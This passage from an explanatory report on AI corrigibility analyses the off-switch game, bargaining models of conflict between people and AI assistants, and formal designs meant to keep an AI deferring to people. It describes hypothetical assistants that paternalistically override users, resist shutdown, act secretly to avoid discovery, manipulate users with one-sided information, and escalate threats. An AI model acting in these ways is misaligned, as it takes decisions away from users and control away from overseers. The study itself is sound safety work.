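Neth's second objection applies even to an ideal reasoner. Alice may mishear the question, lie or deceive herself about what she likes, so Rob can't be sure that her answer reflects her preferences. In Neth's example, with a range of −10 to 90, Rob books without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. However small the error rate, Rob stops asking if he is confident enough.

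Rob still wants to hear what Alice thinks but doesn't want to be bound by it. If there is a 2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob expects slightly less than 40 from deferring to her and exactly 40 from listening and then deciding for itself, because it would make the booking regardless of her answer. Neth finds it little comfort that an AI would listen to people if it then ignored them.

Someone could argue that Rob is behaving sensibly, given how confident it is. Neth grants this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If the AI's deference depends on its initial beliefs about people's preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A mistake about a hotel does little harm, but Neth also imagines an AI confident enough to carry out, without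 asking, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange forever.

The original game makes two further assumptions that fail in ordinary use. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that the game lasts for only one round and that there is no penalty for asking questions. If Rob instead has a hundred rounds and several hotels to propose, and Alice rejects the first and tells it to shut down, it learns that the first hotel is bad but that the second might still please her. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then suggests the next hotel. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting Alice say "wait" as well as "off". If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", Rob can infer that no other hotel would please her.

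Questions also take up people's time. An assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be unbearable, even though it would be perfectly safe. When Rob thought the hotel was worth between −40 and 60, asking gained 8, so it was worth a fair amount of trouble. With the narrower range, asking gains only about 0.4, even if Alice never errs. If answering is more trouble to her than that, Rob serves her better by not asking.

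Freedman and Gleave are more hopeful about these failures because their AIs tend to pause or look for more information when told to shut down, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. This would avert many immediate disasters, but it would not help with an AI like Carey's, whose model rates the rejected plan higher than ever. A commenter on their post similarly argues that human irrationality matters less than it seems, because an AI that knows exactly how people err can allow for their errors. The commenter sees the serious danger as an AI that is wrong about how people err.

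An AI can easily be wrong about what people would want. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), an AI learns a person's tastes from their choices, such as between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. When the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the AI remains under their control only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about their tastes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same researchers, considers people who can't rank two options at all. If they have to choose, they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the AI will conclude that they are erratic.

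Ruth may be in this position. On Monday she might tell the assistant to send the email, and on Tuesday to hold it, because she can't say whether her self-respect matters more than her job. The assistant would conclude that she is often wrong about such emails and would become less inclined to consult her. Yet she has particularly good reason to decide for herself between her self-respect and her job.

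In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that AIs have to be so hard to stop. Staying switched on may serve one of an AI's goals, but the AI may have others, such as respecting people's preferences, that count against resisting shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk and drops it when his owner asks. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but his owner's request changes what he prefers to do.

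An AI could similarly want to save Ruth from her email unless she tells it to stop. It would then stop when she told it to, whether or not her order was evidence of what was good for her. The robot in the off-switch game has no preference of this kind. It defers to the person only because they may know better, so it has no reason to defer once it thinks they don't.

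## How a disagreement about someone's good becomes a struggle for control

Ruth and her assistant can disagree about an email without fighting over it. The assistant could argue against sending it and then send it, or Ruth could agree to wait until morning. A struggle begins when each tries to stop the other from deciding. Ruth changes the settings or tries to turn the assistant off, and the assistant locks the settings or finds a way to keep running. Both lose, because Ruth spends her evening fighting her mail program and the assistant makes things worse for the person it is trying to help.

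### Why fighting needs an explanation

Political scientists have the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would save lives and money by agreeing in advance on the result. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth

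0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30

to each of them, so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why they don't agree on such a split. One is that each side knows things the other doesn't, such as its own strength, and has a reason to misrepresent them. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. The second is that one side would have a reason to break the deal later, and its opponent can see this.

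Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this bargaining model to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. He thinks both causes of war would be unusually strong. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. Those abilities may also grow quickly, which makes it hard to rely on a deal made today. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable AI with a long enough time horizon will choose confrontation by default.

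Goldstein's AIs compete with people for scarce resources. To extend the model to an AI assistant that wants only Ruth's good, we have to suppose that it competes with her for the final say over her decisions. The causes of war mostly remain, even though most of the harm from fighting now falls on Ruth and the assistant wants to spare her that harm.

### Why Ruth cannot see that the assistant means well

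Suppose that 5% of AI assistants are hostile and always override their users, while the other 95% are benign and override them 20% of the time. These numbers are invented. Ruth's assistant refuses to send her email. The probability that it is hostile is now

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.05 / 0.24

or about 21%, four times what it was before. The result depends heavily on how often benign assistants override people.

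| Benign assistants override | Chance of hostility after one override | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 21% | 57% | 87% |
| 5% of the time | 51% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The table treats each override as independent evidence. In practice, a benign assistant that holds back one angry email will probably hold back the next for the same reason, so Ruth learns less from the second than from the first. And a hostile assistant that wanted her trust would send her emails promptly and wait for something more important, so good behaviour would be little evidence that an assistant is benign.

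Even a 21% chance that her assistant is hostile may be enough reason for Ruth to switch it off. If a benign assistant is worth 1 to her and a hostile one is worth -10, she should keep an assistant only while the chance that it is hostile is below about 9%. She was right to keep hers when the chance was 5%, and after one override she is right to switch it off, although it is still probably benign. The assistant knows that it is benign, so from its point of view she is making a mistake. Neither has reasoned badly, but they disagree because they have different information.

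The assistant can tell Ruth that it is acting for her own good, but a hostile assistant would say the same. Similarly, only Ruth knows how much she minds being overruled, and she has a reason to exaggerate it, perhaps by threatening to cancel her subscription, because this may get the assistant to send the email. The assistant has a reason to exaggerate too, about the danger to her job, so each learns to discount what the other says, even when it is true.

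The AIs in Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* are AGIs, meaning AIs with broadly human abilities or better, and they might solve this problem by letting each other inspect copies of themselves. Ruth couldn't learn much from inspecting a copy of her assistant. She would learn more from seeing it do something that a hostile assistant would usually avoid. Suppose that 90% of benign assistants that hold back an email also give the user a button to release it, and only 10% of hostile ones do. If Ruth's assistant held back an email but gave her the button, she could put the chance that it is hostile at 3%, which is lower than before it interfered. But a patient enough hostile assistant would offer the button for emails and leave it out when more was at stake.

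### Why a promise to defer may not hold

Ruth might keep the assistant if it promised to defer to her from now on. Whether she can rely on that promise depends partly on how powerful the assistant will become. Goldstein describes a two-round bargain in which whoever wins a fight in the first round also keeps the prize in the second.

Suppose that control over Ruth's decisions is worth 100 a year. This year, she would have a 90% chance of winning a struggle with the assistant. By next year it will also run her bank account and her work login, and her chance will be only 40%. Fighting costs her 20. If she fights now, she can expect

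0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160

over the two years. If she waits, fighting next year will be worth only 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to her, so the assistant won't have to leave her more than that. Even if it lets her make every decision this year, she gets just 120 in total. She should therefore switch it off now, before it has done anything wrong. Both would prefer a deal that guaranteed her, say, 70 next year, but she has no way to enforce one. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more dangerous later.

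As its power grew, a benevolent assistant would leave Ruth only as much say as it thought was good for her, though it would not use that power to take her money. This makes its promises unreliable. It would break a promise when it thought she would be better off, whereas a selfish partner would do so for its own gain. Its promises would therefore fail in just those cases where they disagreed most about what was good for her.

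Ruth can't bribe the assistant either. Fearon points out that states can often settle a dispute with money or with concessions on some other issue, but the assistant wants nothing for itself. Ruth can only offer to look after herself in some other way, such as by ringing a friend before she sends the email.

The final say also looks hard to divide, though this may be the smallest of the obstacles. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Clifton notes that if two countries drew lots for a holy site, the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to. Powell (2006) argues more generally that disputes over indivisible prizes are really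 failures of commitment.

This seems right for Ruth. She and the assistant could easily divide the final say by subject, with the assistant managing her savings while she decides how to treat other people. But someone has to decide whether an email to her manager about her pension is about money or about how she treats people. If the assistant decides, it can move the boundary whenever it thinks that would be good for her.

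Goldstein also notices that a deal about an off switch is difficult because it changes how powerful each side is. If Ruth gave up her off switch in return for a promise that the assistant would always send her emails, she would lose her only means of holding it to the promise.

### When a protest counts as a symptom

An assistant that takes Ruth's anger as a sign that she isn't choosing freely can make that sign less reliable by overruling her. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that she is too distressed to decide, and assumes that distressed people protest 90% of the time and calm people 30%. But people who have just lost a freedom tend to want it back, so suppose that calm people protest 80% of the time when an assistant has overruled them.

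Ruth protests, and the assistant raises its estimate that she is distressed from 30% to 56%. If it had allowed for its own part in provoking her, it would have raised the estimate only to 33%. After a second protest, its estimate is 79%, when it should be 35%.

Ruth then starts writing her emails on a phone that the assistant can't see, and stops telling it how her day went. It no longer sees the many sensible decisions she makes, and most of what it does see is her arguing with it. It may also take her secrecy as a symptom. So it trusts her judgment less and overrides her more often, and each override makes her more suspicious of it and gives her more reason to hide things.

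Better data could correct the assistant's estimate of how often calm people protest. But to collect that data, the assistant would have to give way to some protests and see from the results which ones it should have listened to.

How far each side goes depends on what it expects from the other. Goldstein uses a simple game to describe how wars stay limited. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. A side that goes all out against one that holds back gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If Ruth expects a hostile assistant to go all out and a benign one to hold back, she has reason to switch from holding back to going all out after two overrides in the example above, because she then thinks the assistant is 57% likely to be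 hostile.

Armies often limit wars by recognizing obvious lines, such as a river or the ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein points out that many of these lines work because both sides have something similar to lose, such as cities and civilians, and an AI may have neither. Ruth likewise can't respond in kind if her assistant delays her mail, so her mildest effective response may be to switch the assistant off.

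Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in the magazine *Astounding* in 1947, is a thought experiment about such a loop with nothing to stop it. Machines called humanoids follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When obeying someone would put them at risk, the humanoids guard them instead. They give people splendid houses for free, but Aurora Underhill's husband can't open his own bathroom door. They also take away Aurora's needles, her sweets, and her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

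Sledge, who invented the humanoids, assumes that nearly everyone is grateful for them until a man breaks into his office and tries to kill him. He learns after the attack that many people have needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy with their care. He had not heard their complaints because the humanoids had given these treatments to the people who complained. The humanoids conclude from the attack that their defences are too weak, and prepare to move everyone off the planet.

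In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", Sledge orders the humanoids never to interfere with him. When he tries to change their Prime Directive, they ignore that order because the Directive ranks above it. Years later they operate on his brain and say that a tumour had given him the irrational belief that he disliked the Directive. Underhill, who has watched this, assures them he is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation.

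A story can't show how real AIs would behave, and Williamson made his plot easier to construct by giving the humanoids a goal they never question and the power to rewrite people's minds. The story is useful because it shows how the humanoids spoil their own evidence. People they have operated on say they are happy, and so do people who fear an operation, so nobody could tell the humanoids if they were wrong about what makes people happy.

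### Assistants that serve their users and still fight

People may also get drawn into conflicts between AIs that are each trying to serve someone. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how AIs that try to do what their own overseers want could still end up in conflicts that the overseers would not endorse. The Center thinks this takes two failures. First, the AI must either be bad at some part of cooperation or misunderstand what its overseer wants in a dispute. Second, consulting the overseer must fail to prevent the conflict.

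Suppose that Ruth's manager has an assistant too. Ruth's assistant is trying to get her credit for the analysis, so it threatens to send the board the file's full history unless her manager names her in the minutes. His assistant has already committed to reporting anyone who makes threats, to protect him from blackmail. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments. Each assistant may have had good reason to expect the other to back down, but both follow through, and Ruth and her manager end up facing an inquiry they didn't want.

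Ruth's assistant could have asked her first. If an AI is trying to do what its overseer wants, the Center expects it to check with the overseer before doing anything irreversible, such as starting a destructive conflict. But the two assistants might settle the matter in seconds while Ruth is asleep, or she might approve the threat without foreseeing the consequences.

Obedience would not always have prevented conflict. Clifton warns that an AI could learn from people's behaviour to be more aggressive than they would want on reflection. If Ruth's assistant had learned to negotiate from her angry emails, it could have fought her manager harder than she would have the next day. That risk gives the assistant a reason to look beyond what she says tonight. But the Center counts a conflict as unendorsed if the overseer would not have endorsed it on reflection when the AI was deployed. Because this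 test relies on an idealized preference, an assistant that fought her manager against her orders could argue that a more reflective Ruth would have approved.

### Why the struggle may never start

Caring about someone does make it easier to reach a deal with them. Suppose that, like Fearon's two people, Ruth and her assistant each value the final say at 100, have an even chance of winning it in a fight, and lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. A selfish assistant would expect to gain 30 from a fight, so it would settle for just over three tenths of the final say. An assistant that also counts Ruth's 20 as its own loss would expect to gain only 10, so it would settle for just over a tenth.

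This helps less when more is at stake. If the final say were worth 1,000 to each of them instead of 100, and fighting cost the same, the deals that both prefer to fighting would cover only 6% of the prize instead of 60%. An assistant that thinks Ruth is about to ruin her life has less room to compromise than one that thinks she is about to send a rude email.

An assistant that understands people well enough to predict their regrets should also be able to predict their anger and resistance. Suppose the assistant expects that holding back the email would do Ruth 8 units of good, but thinks there is a 30% chance that she would then stop using the assistant and lose 40 units of good that it could have done her over the next year. The expected loss is 12 units, which outweighs the 8 gained, so the assistant does better by warning her and then sending the email. Seen this way, the humanoids are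 remarkably bad at predicting what their care will do to people, so they are not benevolent machines that know better.

But an assistant with foresight can also learn to act secretly. If it could withhold the email with only a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss would fall from 12 to 2 and the override would be worthwhile again. The override would then stop being worthwhile only if discovery harmed Ruth by more than 160, perhaps because she would never trust any assistant again. The argument is also weaker for an AI that people can't stop, since it doesn't risk being switched off. Such an AI would refrain from overruling people only if it counted their anger and helplessness as harms in themselves and didn't try to cure those feelings.

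A better reason for a benevolent assistant to show restraint is that Ruth needs to be able to recognize a hostile one. In the earlier example, she could infer fairly little from an override because benign assistants also override people 20% of the time. If she knew that benign assistants never overrode a clear refusal, a single override would expose a hostile assistant. She would sometimes send an email she regretted, but an assistant that cared about her might accept that to protect her from the 5% of assistants that are hostile. One assistant can't give her this protection on its own, because she has to know that all benign assistants follow the same rule.

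## Formal designs that keep an AI deferring

Ruth could trust her assistant more easily if she knew that no benign assistant would ever override a clear refusal. Researchers have proposed several designs that would make an AI defer to people more reliably. A good design has to keep working after the AI has learned most of what people can teach it, when fully updated deference becomes a danger. Milli and colleagues' burn-in test doesn't help at that stage because it runs only at the start.

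The designs are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose Ruth's assistant also manages her money. She tells it to put her $40,000 in savings into her sister's new restaurant. The assistant has read the business plan and expects the restaurant to fail. It warns her, and she repeats the order.

The assistant knows more about business than Ruth does, but that doesn't settle who should decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) starts from the result that if you would adopt an expert's beliefs once you learned them, you should normally also be willing to let the expert decide for you. This result assumes that you and the expert share values, but Ruth may care more about her sister than about the money.

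### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

The simplest design has the AI ask before it acts. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a rule for when it should ask. The AI estimates how good a result it can expect if it takes its best action now, and how good if it first hears the answer to a question. The difference is the value of the question, and the AI asks only if that value outweighs the burden of interrupting the person.

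Suppose that investing is worth 20 to Ruth if she would be glad to have helped her sister even after losing the money, and −30 if she wouldn't. Keeping the money is worth 0. The assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she would be glad, so it values investing at

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−30) = −15

and would keep the money if it had to decide alone. If it asks her and she answers correctly, it invests only when she would be glad, which is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. The assistant should therefore ask unless answering costs Ruth more than 6.

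Now suppose the assistant has become more confident and puts the chance that Ruth would be glad at only 10%. It also thinks that 10% of her answers are misleading. If she says she would be glad, the assistant concludes that the odds are even, and an even chance of 20 or −30 is worth −5. It would keep the money whatever she said, so asking is worth 0, and the assistant won't ask if answering takes her any effort.

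Like Rob with Alice's hotel, the assistant isn't bound by the answer even when it asks. The rule therefore helps the AI find out what someone wants, but it doesn't protect people who have already said what they want if the AI thinks they are mistaken.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule by having two language models estimate what a user might want, imagine the possible answers to a question and calculate the value of asking it. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also accounts for the stakes. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10 points and a correctly guessed animal earned 1, so the same amount of doubt could justify much more questioning about a disease than about an animal.

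Dong and colleagues' rule did less well in a later comparison. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. They measured the burden on users by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or not worth asking. A version of the rule earned slightly less reward than unrestricted asking (47.4 versus 49.4 out of 100) and placed slightly more burden on users. Limiting the models to between one and three questions reduced the burden by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward.

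A limit on questions can be dangerous, because a model that has used them up goes ahead without asking. But Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a company's policy requires, and these apply however confident the AI is. A bank could require Ruth's assistant to confirm every payment over $1,000 with her, which would stop it from moving her savings somewhere safer without telling her. The requirement would not make the assistant send a payment it had decided against.

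An AI that can always ask for human supervision won't necessarily do so. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots that can each act or request supervision. Whether they request it depends on how rational they believe the human is and what they believe about their situation. When the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them requests supervision more often as the human becomes less rational, which a designer would have trouble predicting.

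### Ranking deference above usefulness

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes waiting for approval a goal in itself, instead of a way to learn what someone wants, and ranks it above usefulness. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of five objectives. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions if usefulness can range from −30 to 30 and an irreversible step receives the full penalty of 1.

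| Objective | What it rewards or penalizes | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | rewards waiting for approval; penalizes acting at once or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | 123 |
| Switch access | penalizes changing how likely the off switch is to work | −1 to 0 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | rewards sending only true messages | −1 to 1 | 62 |
| Reversibility | penalizes closing off future options | −1 to 0 | 61 |
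| Usefulness | rewards doing the task well | −30 to 30 | 1 |

An assistant that waits scores 123 for deference, and one that acts at once scores −123, a difference of 246. Acting at once could gain it at most 124 from truthfulness, 61 from reversibility and 60 from usefulness, a total of 245, so waiting always scores higher. The doctor in Groll's example also gave weight to his patient's refusal, but a large enough benefit would have outweighed it. Here the designer first caps the benefit and then chooses weights so that the capped benefit can't outweigh deference.

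The assistant therefore waits even if it is certain the restaurant will fail or thinks Ruth is hopeless with money, because neither belief changes its score for waiting. Garber and colleagues found that, in their game, giving a person more information could make an AI consult them less. Nayebi points out that this design also avoids that problem.

A real AI would have to learn these objectives from data and would make errors. Nayebi proves that the chance of its acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step rises at most in proportion to those errors, and that wider gaps between the weights lower this limit. The objectives are still hard to measure well. When Nayebi wrote, the available measures of truthfulness and reversibility worked for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), and extending them to agents that work for hours would need much more data. Somebody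 could also tamper with the AI, and Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered AI will ever misbehave, although inspectors can check a limited number of steps.

Nayebi proves that an AI can be correctable without being beneficial, or the reverse. To guarantee that people won't lose on average, Nayebi adds the assumptions that switching the AI off isn't harmful on average and that the person is vigilant, meaning that they always stop the AI when its action looks worse than switching it off. Ruth isn't vigilant about the restaurant. If the assistant proposes the investment and waits, she will approve it and may lose her savings.

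### When more autonomy cannot harm the person

Waiting for approval at every step would make an assistant very slow. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an AI that learns when to ask. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and the human is overseeing, the human can replace its action with another or shut it down. Otherwise the AI's action goes ahead, so the human cannot intervene when the AI acts without asking.

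Overman and Bayati give a condition under which the AI's freedom to act can't harm the human. The two must be playing a potential game, in which a shared quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own result whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's result is therefore the potential plus an amount that only the other player's strategy can affect.

Suppose the assistant gains 5 by acting instead of asking. The potential must have risen by 5, so Ruth gains 5 plus any change in the private part of her payoff. Overman and Bayati assume that this private part doesn't fall when the assistant stops asking. Under that assumption, Ruth can't lose when the assistant gains by acting instead of asking.

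The theorem's ask-burden assumption is that people lose nothing when an AI stops asking them. This fits people who find questions a nuisance, but not those who value being consulted. If Ruth loses 8 because the assistant decided about her savings without her, she ends up 3 worse off even though the potential rose. Shiffrin argues that taking over someone's decision wrongs them even if it helps them. Because of its assumption, the theorem can't show that an AI's autonomy is harmless in that sense.

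The guarantee weakens gradually if the players' rewards don't match. Suppose that each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most 0.1 per step, and that each step counts 1% less than the one before. A change that benefits the AI could then reduce the human's total reward by up to 4 × 0.1/0.01 = 40. Small differences add up over time, so the guarantee is much stronger for a brief task than for an assistant that someone uses for years.

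A designer can meet both conditions by giving the AI and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties when the AI asks or the human oversees. Overman and Bayati tried this on 144 tasks in which an AI uses tools such as email or payment services. One instruction was to place a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with no asset or amount specified. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

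These results show that two learners can coordinate well when they agree on what is risky. But another language model played the human, and the designers had labelled the risky steps in advance. Ruth and her assistant disagree about which steps are risky. The assistant will ask her before putting all her savings into a single business if that is on the list of unsafe actions, and she can then overrule its advice. But it can keep her money against her orders without asking if nobody listed that as unsafe.

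### Accepting shutdown without guessing what people want

All these designs need some account of what people want, even if it is only a list of unsafe actions, but Elliott Thornley's doesn't need one to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. In Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the AI has preferences only between "lives" of the same length, where a life ends when someone shuts the AI down. It may prefer earning Ruth more money this week to earning her less, but it has no preference between running for a week and running for a year, whatever it would achieve in that time. Having no preference means it would choose between them at random.

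Thornley then argues that a competent AI won't give anything up to influence something it has no preference about. If a shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of your free ice cream, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to rig the wheel. In the same way, the AI won't give anything up to make a longer life more likely.

Here is Thornley's main example with dollars in place of paperclips. The AI can allow shutdown or spend $1 on resisting it.

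| | Switched off early | Switched off later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | earns $1 (90% likely) | earns $3 (10% likely) | $1.20 |
| Resist | earns $0 (10% likely) | earns $2 (90% likely) | $1.80 |

An ordinary AI that maximizes its average earnings resists shutdown. Thornley's AI compares allowing and resisting shutdown separately for each time it could be switched off. Allowing shutdown earns more whether the AI is switched off early or late, so the AI allows it. This doesn't depend on what the AI thinks Ruth wants or whether it believes she is making a mistake.

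The argument assumes that resisting shutdown always sets back the AI's goals at least slightly. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because the AI could have used the time or computing power to pursue them. An exception would be an AI that happens to build a factory on top of its off switch because that is the best site. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an AI down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

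The AI also ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down, which has a stranger side effect. In one of Thornley's examples, an AI can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2, but stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100. An AI that maximized average earnings would choose the legal option, which is worth about $100, compared with $3 for stealing. Thornley's AI steals because stealing brings in more money both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can at least shut this AI down and retrain it to dislike theft, as often as necessary.

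Thorstad objects that the design makes AIs less useful. An AI that won't pay to keep running would refuse to spend $5 to postpone a shutdown, even if another year's work would earn Ruth $5,000. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which AIs collected coins in a simple game and could press a button to lengthen it. The AIs trained in Thornley's way collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but chose at random whether to extend the game. Thorstad points out that designers could make the loss from choosing at random as large as they liked by adding more coins to the longer game. Designers would gladly accept that loss if AIs were otherwise likely to resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but Thorstad doubts that they are.

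The loss matters less for Ruth's assistant, since she can decide how long to keep it running. Thornley's AI can still make long-term investments. It would give up $1 today for $3 tomorrow, because it acts as though it couldn't affect its chance of surviving until then. It may know that it could, but it doesn't care about that chance.

### Limiting unrequested help to steps that people can undo

An assistant can do a lot of good without being asked. Ruth might be pleased to find that it had moved her savings to an account with a higher interest rate. A designer could allow this kind of help as long as Ruth hears about it, has time to veto it and can undo it.

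Nayebi's reversibility objective is one way to measure the last condition. The AI takes a set of goals someone might have and estimates how much an action would change the chance of achieving each, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the average change. Suppose Ruth has three possible goals, which are to withdraw her money today, invest it in the restaurant, and switch the assistant off. Moving the money to another instant-access account affects none of them, so the penalty is 0. Locking it into a five-year bond rules out the first two, so the penalty is 2/3.

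Small steps can add up to a large loss of control even if Ruth could undo each one. If the assistant takes over her bills in March, her savings in May and her pension in July, by autumn she may no longer know where her money is. Nayebi's model therefore includes a measure that rises as people lose control, and a corrigible AI must not choose an action expected to raise it more than doing nothing would.

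The measure has a serious weakness for overrides. It compares every action with doing nothing, so refusing an order always gets a penalty of 0. If the restaurant needs the money by Friday and the assistant waits until Saturday, Ruth permanently loses her chance to invest, but the penalty is still 0. A designer could fix this by comparing the assistant's conduct with carrying out her order. The measure would then treat holding the payment for an hour as reversible and holding it past Friday as irreversible.

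### What happens to Ruth's savings

| Design | When Ruth insists on investing | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking when it is worth it | the assistant asks if it is unsure, but keeps the money if it is confident | its confidence may be misplaced |
| Ranking deference first | it waits for her approval before any action of its own | it may never propose the investment |
| The Oversight Game | it asks if the designers listed the decision as risky | she can't intervene if it acts without asking |
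| Accepting shutdown | it may refuse, but lets her switch it off | it may do something reckless first |
| Reversible steps | it may hold the payment briefly and tell her | the delay may outlast the offer |

Most of these designs protect Ruth's power to stop the assistant better than her power to make it do something. Nayebi also calls the first objective "command-compliance", but the formula rewards the assistant only for waiting for approval. An assistant that kept her money where it was and waited would fully satisfy the formula. Thornley's design likewise guarantees that she can shut the assistant down, but not that it will follow her orders.

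Being able to stop the assistant is enough only if Ruth has another way to act, such as logging in to her bank and making the payment herself. If the assistant holds the only password, she can switch it off and still be unable to reach her money. To ensure that her orders are also carried out, a designer could add a fixed rule that the assistant makes any lawful payment she confirms twice. This would leave Ruth free to make a bad investment, even if she and the assistant still disagreed about the restaurant.

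### Can a deferring AI still get its way?

An AI that never overrides people can still influence what they ask for. Nayebi's assistant is meant to be as useful as it can be once it has satisfied the higher objectives. If it measures usefulness by its own view of Ruth's welfare, it has a reason to talk her out of the investment.

Suppose she is 60% likely to invest after a balanced account of the risks. If the assistant instead shows her a story about a bankrupt restaurant every morning and never mentions her sister's full order book, the probability falls to 20%. At its more confident estimate, the assistant expects her to lose 25 if she invests, so it gains 0.4 × 25 = 10 by giving the one-sided account. Its gain from manipulating her grows with the loss it expects.

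A rule against lying wouldn't prevent this, because every story could be true. Nayebi's truthfulness objective applies to each message separately and doesn't limit what the assistant leaves out. Thornley's design also offers only partial protection. The AI won't use any resources to persuade Ruth not to switch it off, but if its goal is a high bank balance, it still has a reason to persuade her not to invest.

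A ban on overrides could therefore make things worse if it led the assistant to filter what Ruth reads. By Cholbi's ranking, filtering her reading would wrong her more than openly refusing to make the payment.

A rule against manipulation is hard to write because good advice also changes people's minds. Thornley points out that whether an AI is resisting shutdown depends partly on human preferences, since avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. An AI that misunderstands what people want may also misjudge which kinds of influence they would accept.

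Designers can rule out the clearest cases without a complete definition. They could require the assistant to state its recommendation openly, include the best evidence against it, and not raise the subject again unless something has changed. Ruth or an auditor could check all three from a record of the conversation. The assistant might still influence her by its tone or timing, but she would know which way it was trying to push her.

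### Should an AI defer to everyone?

Strict deference causes a different problem when the person giving the orders is malicious. If a thief unlocks Ruth's phone and tells the assistant to empty her account, an assistant that obeys whoever is holding the phone will do it. The same obedience would be far more dangerous in an AI that served a dictator, who would no longer need soldiers or officials willing to carry out his orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. According to the paper, making an AI corrigible while keeping its ethical limits on misuse is an unsolved problem.

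Advocates of conditional deference want an AI to accept only legitimate corrections. In an ambitious version, a correction is legitimate if the AI's designers would have wanted it had they been well enough informed. Similarly, a good accountant follows her employer's instructions but won't falsify the books, and by refusing she may serve the company better than her boss does. This condition might also reduce manipulation, because the AI would gain nothing by tricking someone into giving it a correction that informed people wouldn't want.

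Critics reply that the condition brings back the problem that deference was meant to solve. The AI has to idealize people's preferences to decide what they would want if they were informed, and it may do this badly. An AI with a sound model of people will accept the right corrections but seldom need them, while one with a faulty model needs correction but uses that same model to decide whether to accept it. Carey's faulty AI, which grew more confident when someone protested about noise, would conclude that a better-informed person would want it to carry on.

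Thorstad proposes a narrower condition, based on the situation instead of the person's wishes. An AI might reasonably finish some tasks before it shuts down, so Thorstad requires it to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, above all when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. But an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe by mistake may not realize it. Thorstad expects the AI to take an urgent shutdown request as a warning, because people would have little reason to make one if all were well. *The Veto Variable* points out that this doesn't help with an AI that considers its goal settled and treats human intervention as interference.

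Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by using conditions that don't depend on the AI's view of what is good for someone. The assistant can check that the order comes from Ruth by asking for a password or calling her. For a payment of $40,000, it can require a second confirmation the next day, if the offer will still be open. A thief would probably fail these tests, but Ruth would pass them even if the assistant thought her foolish.

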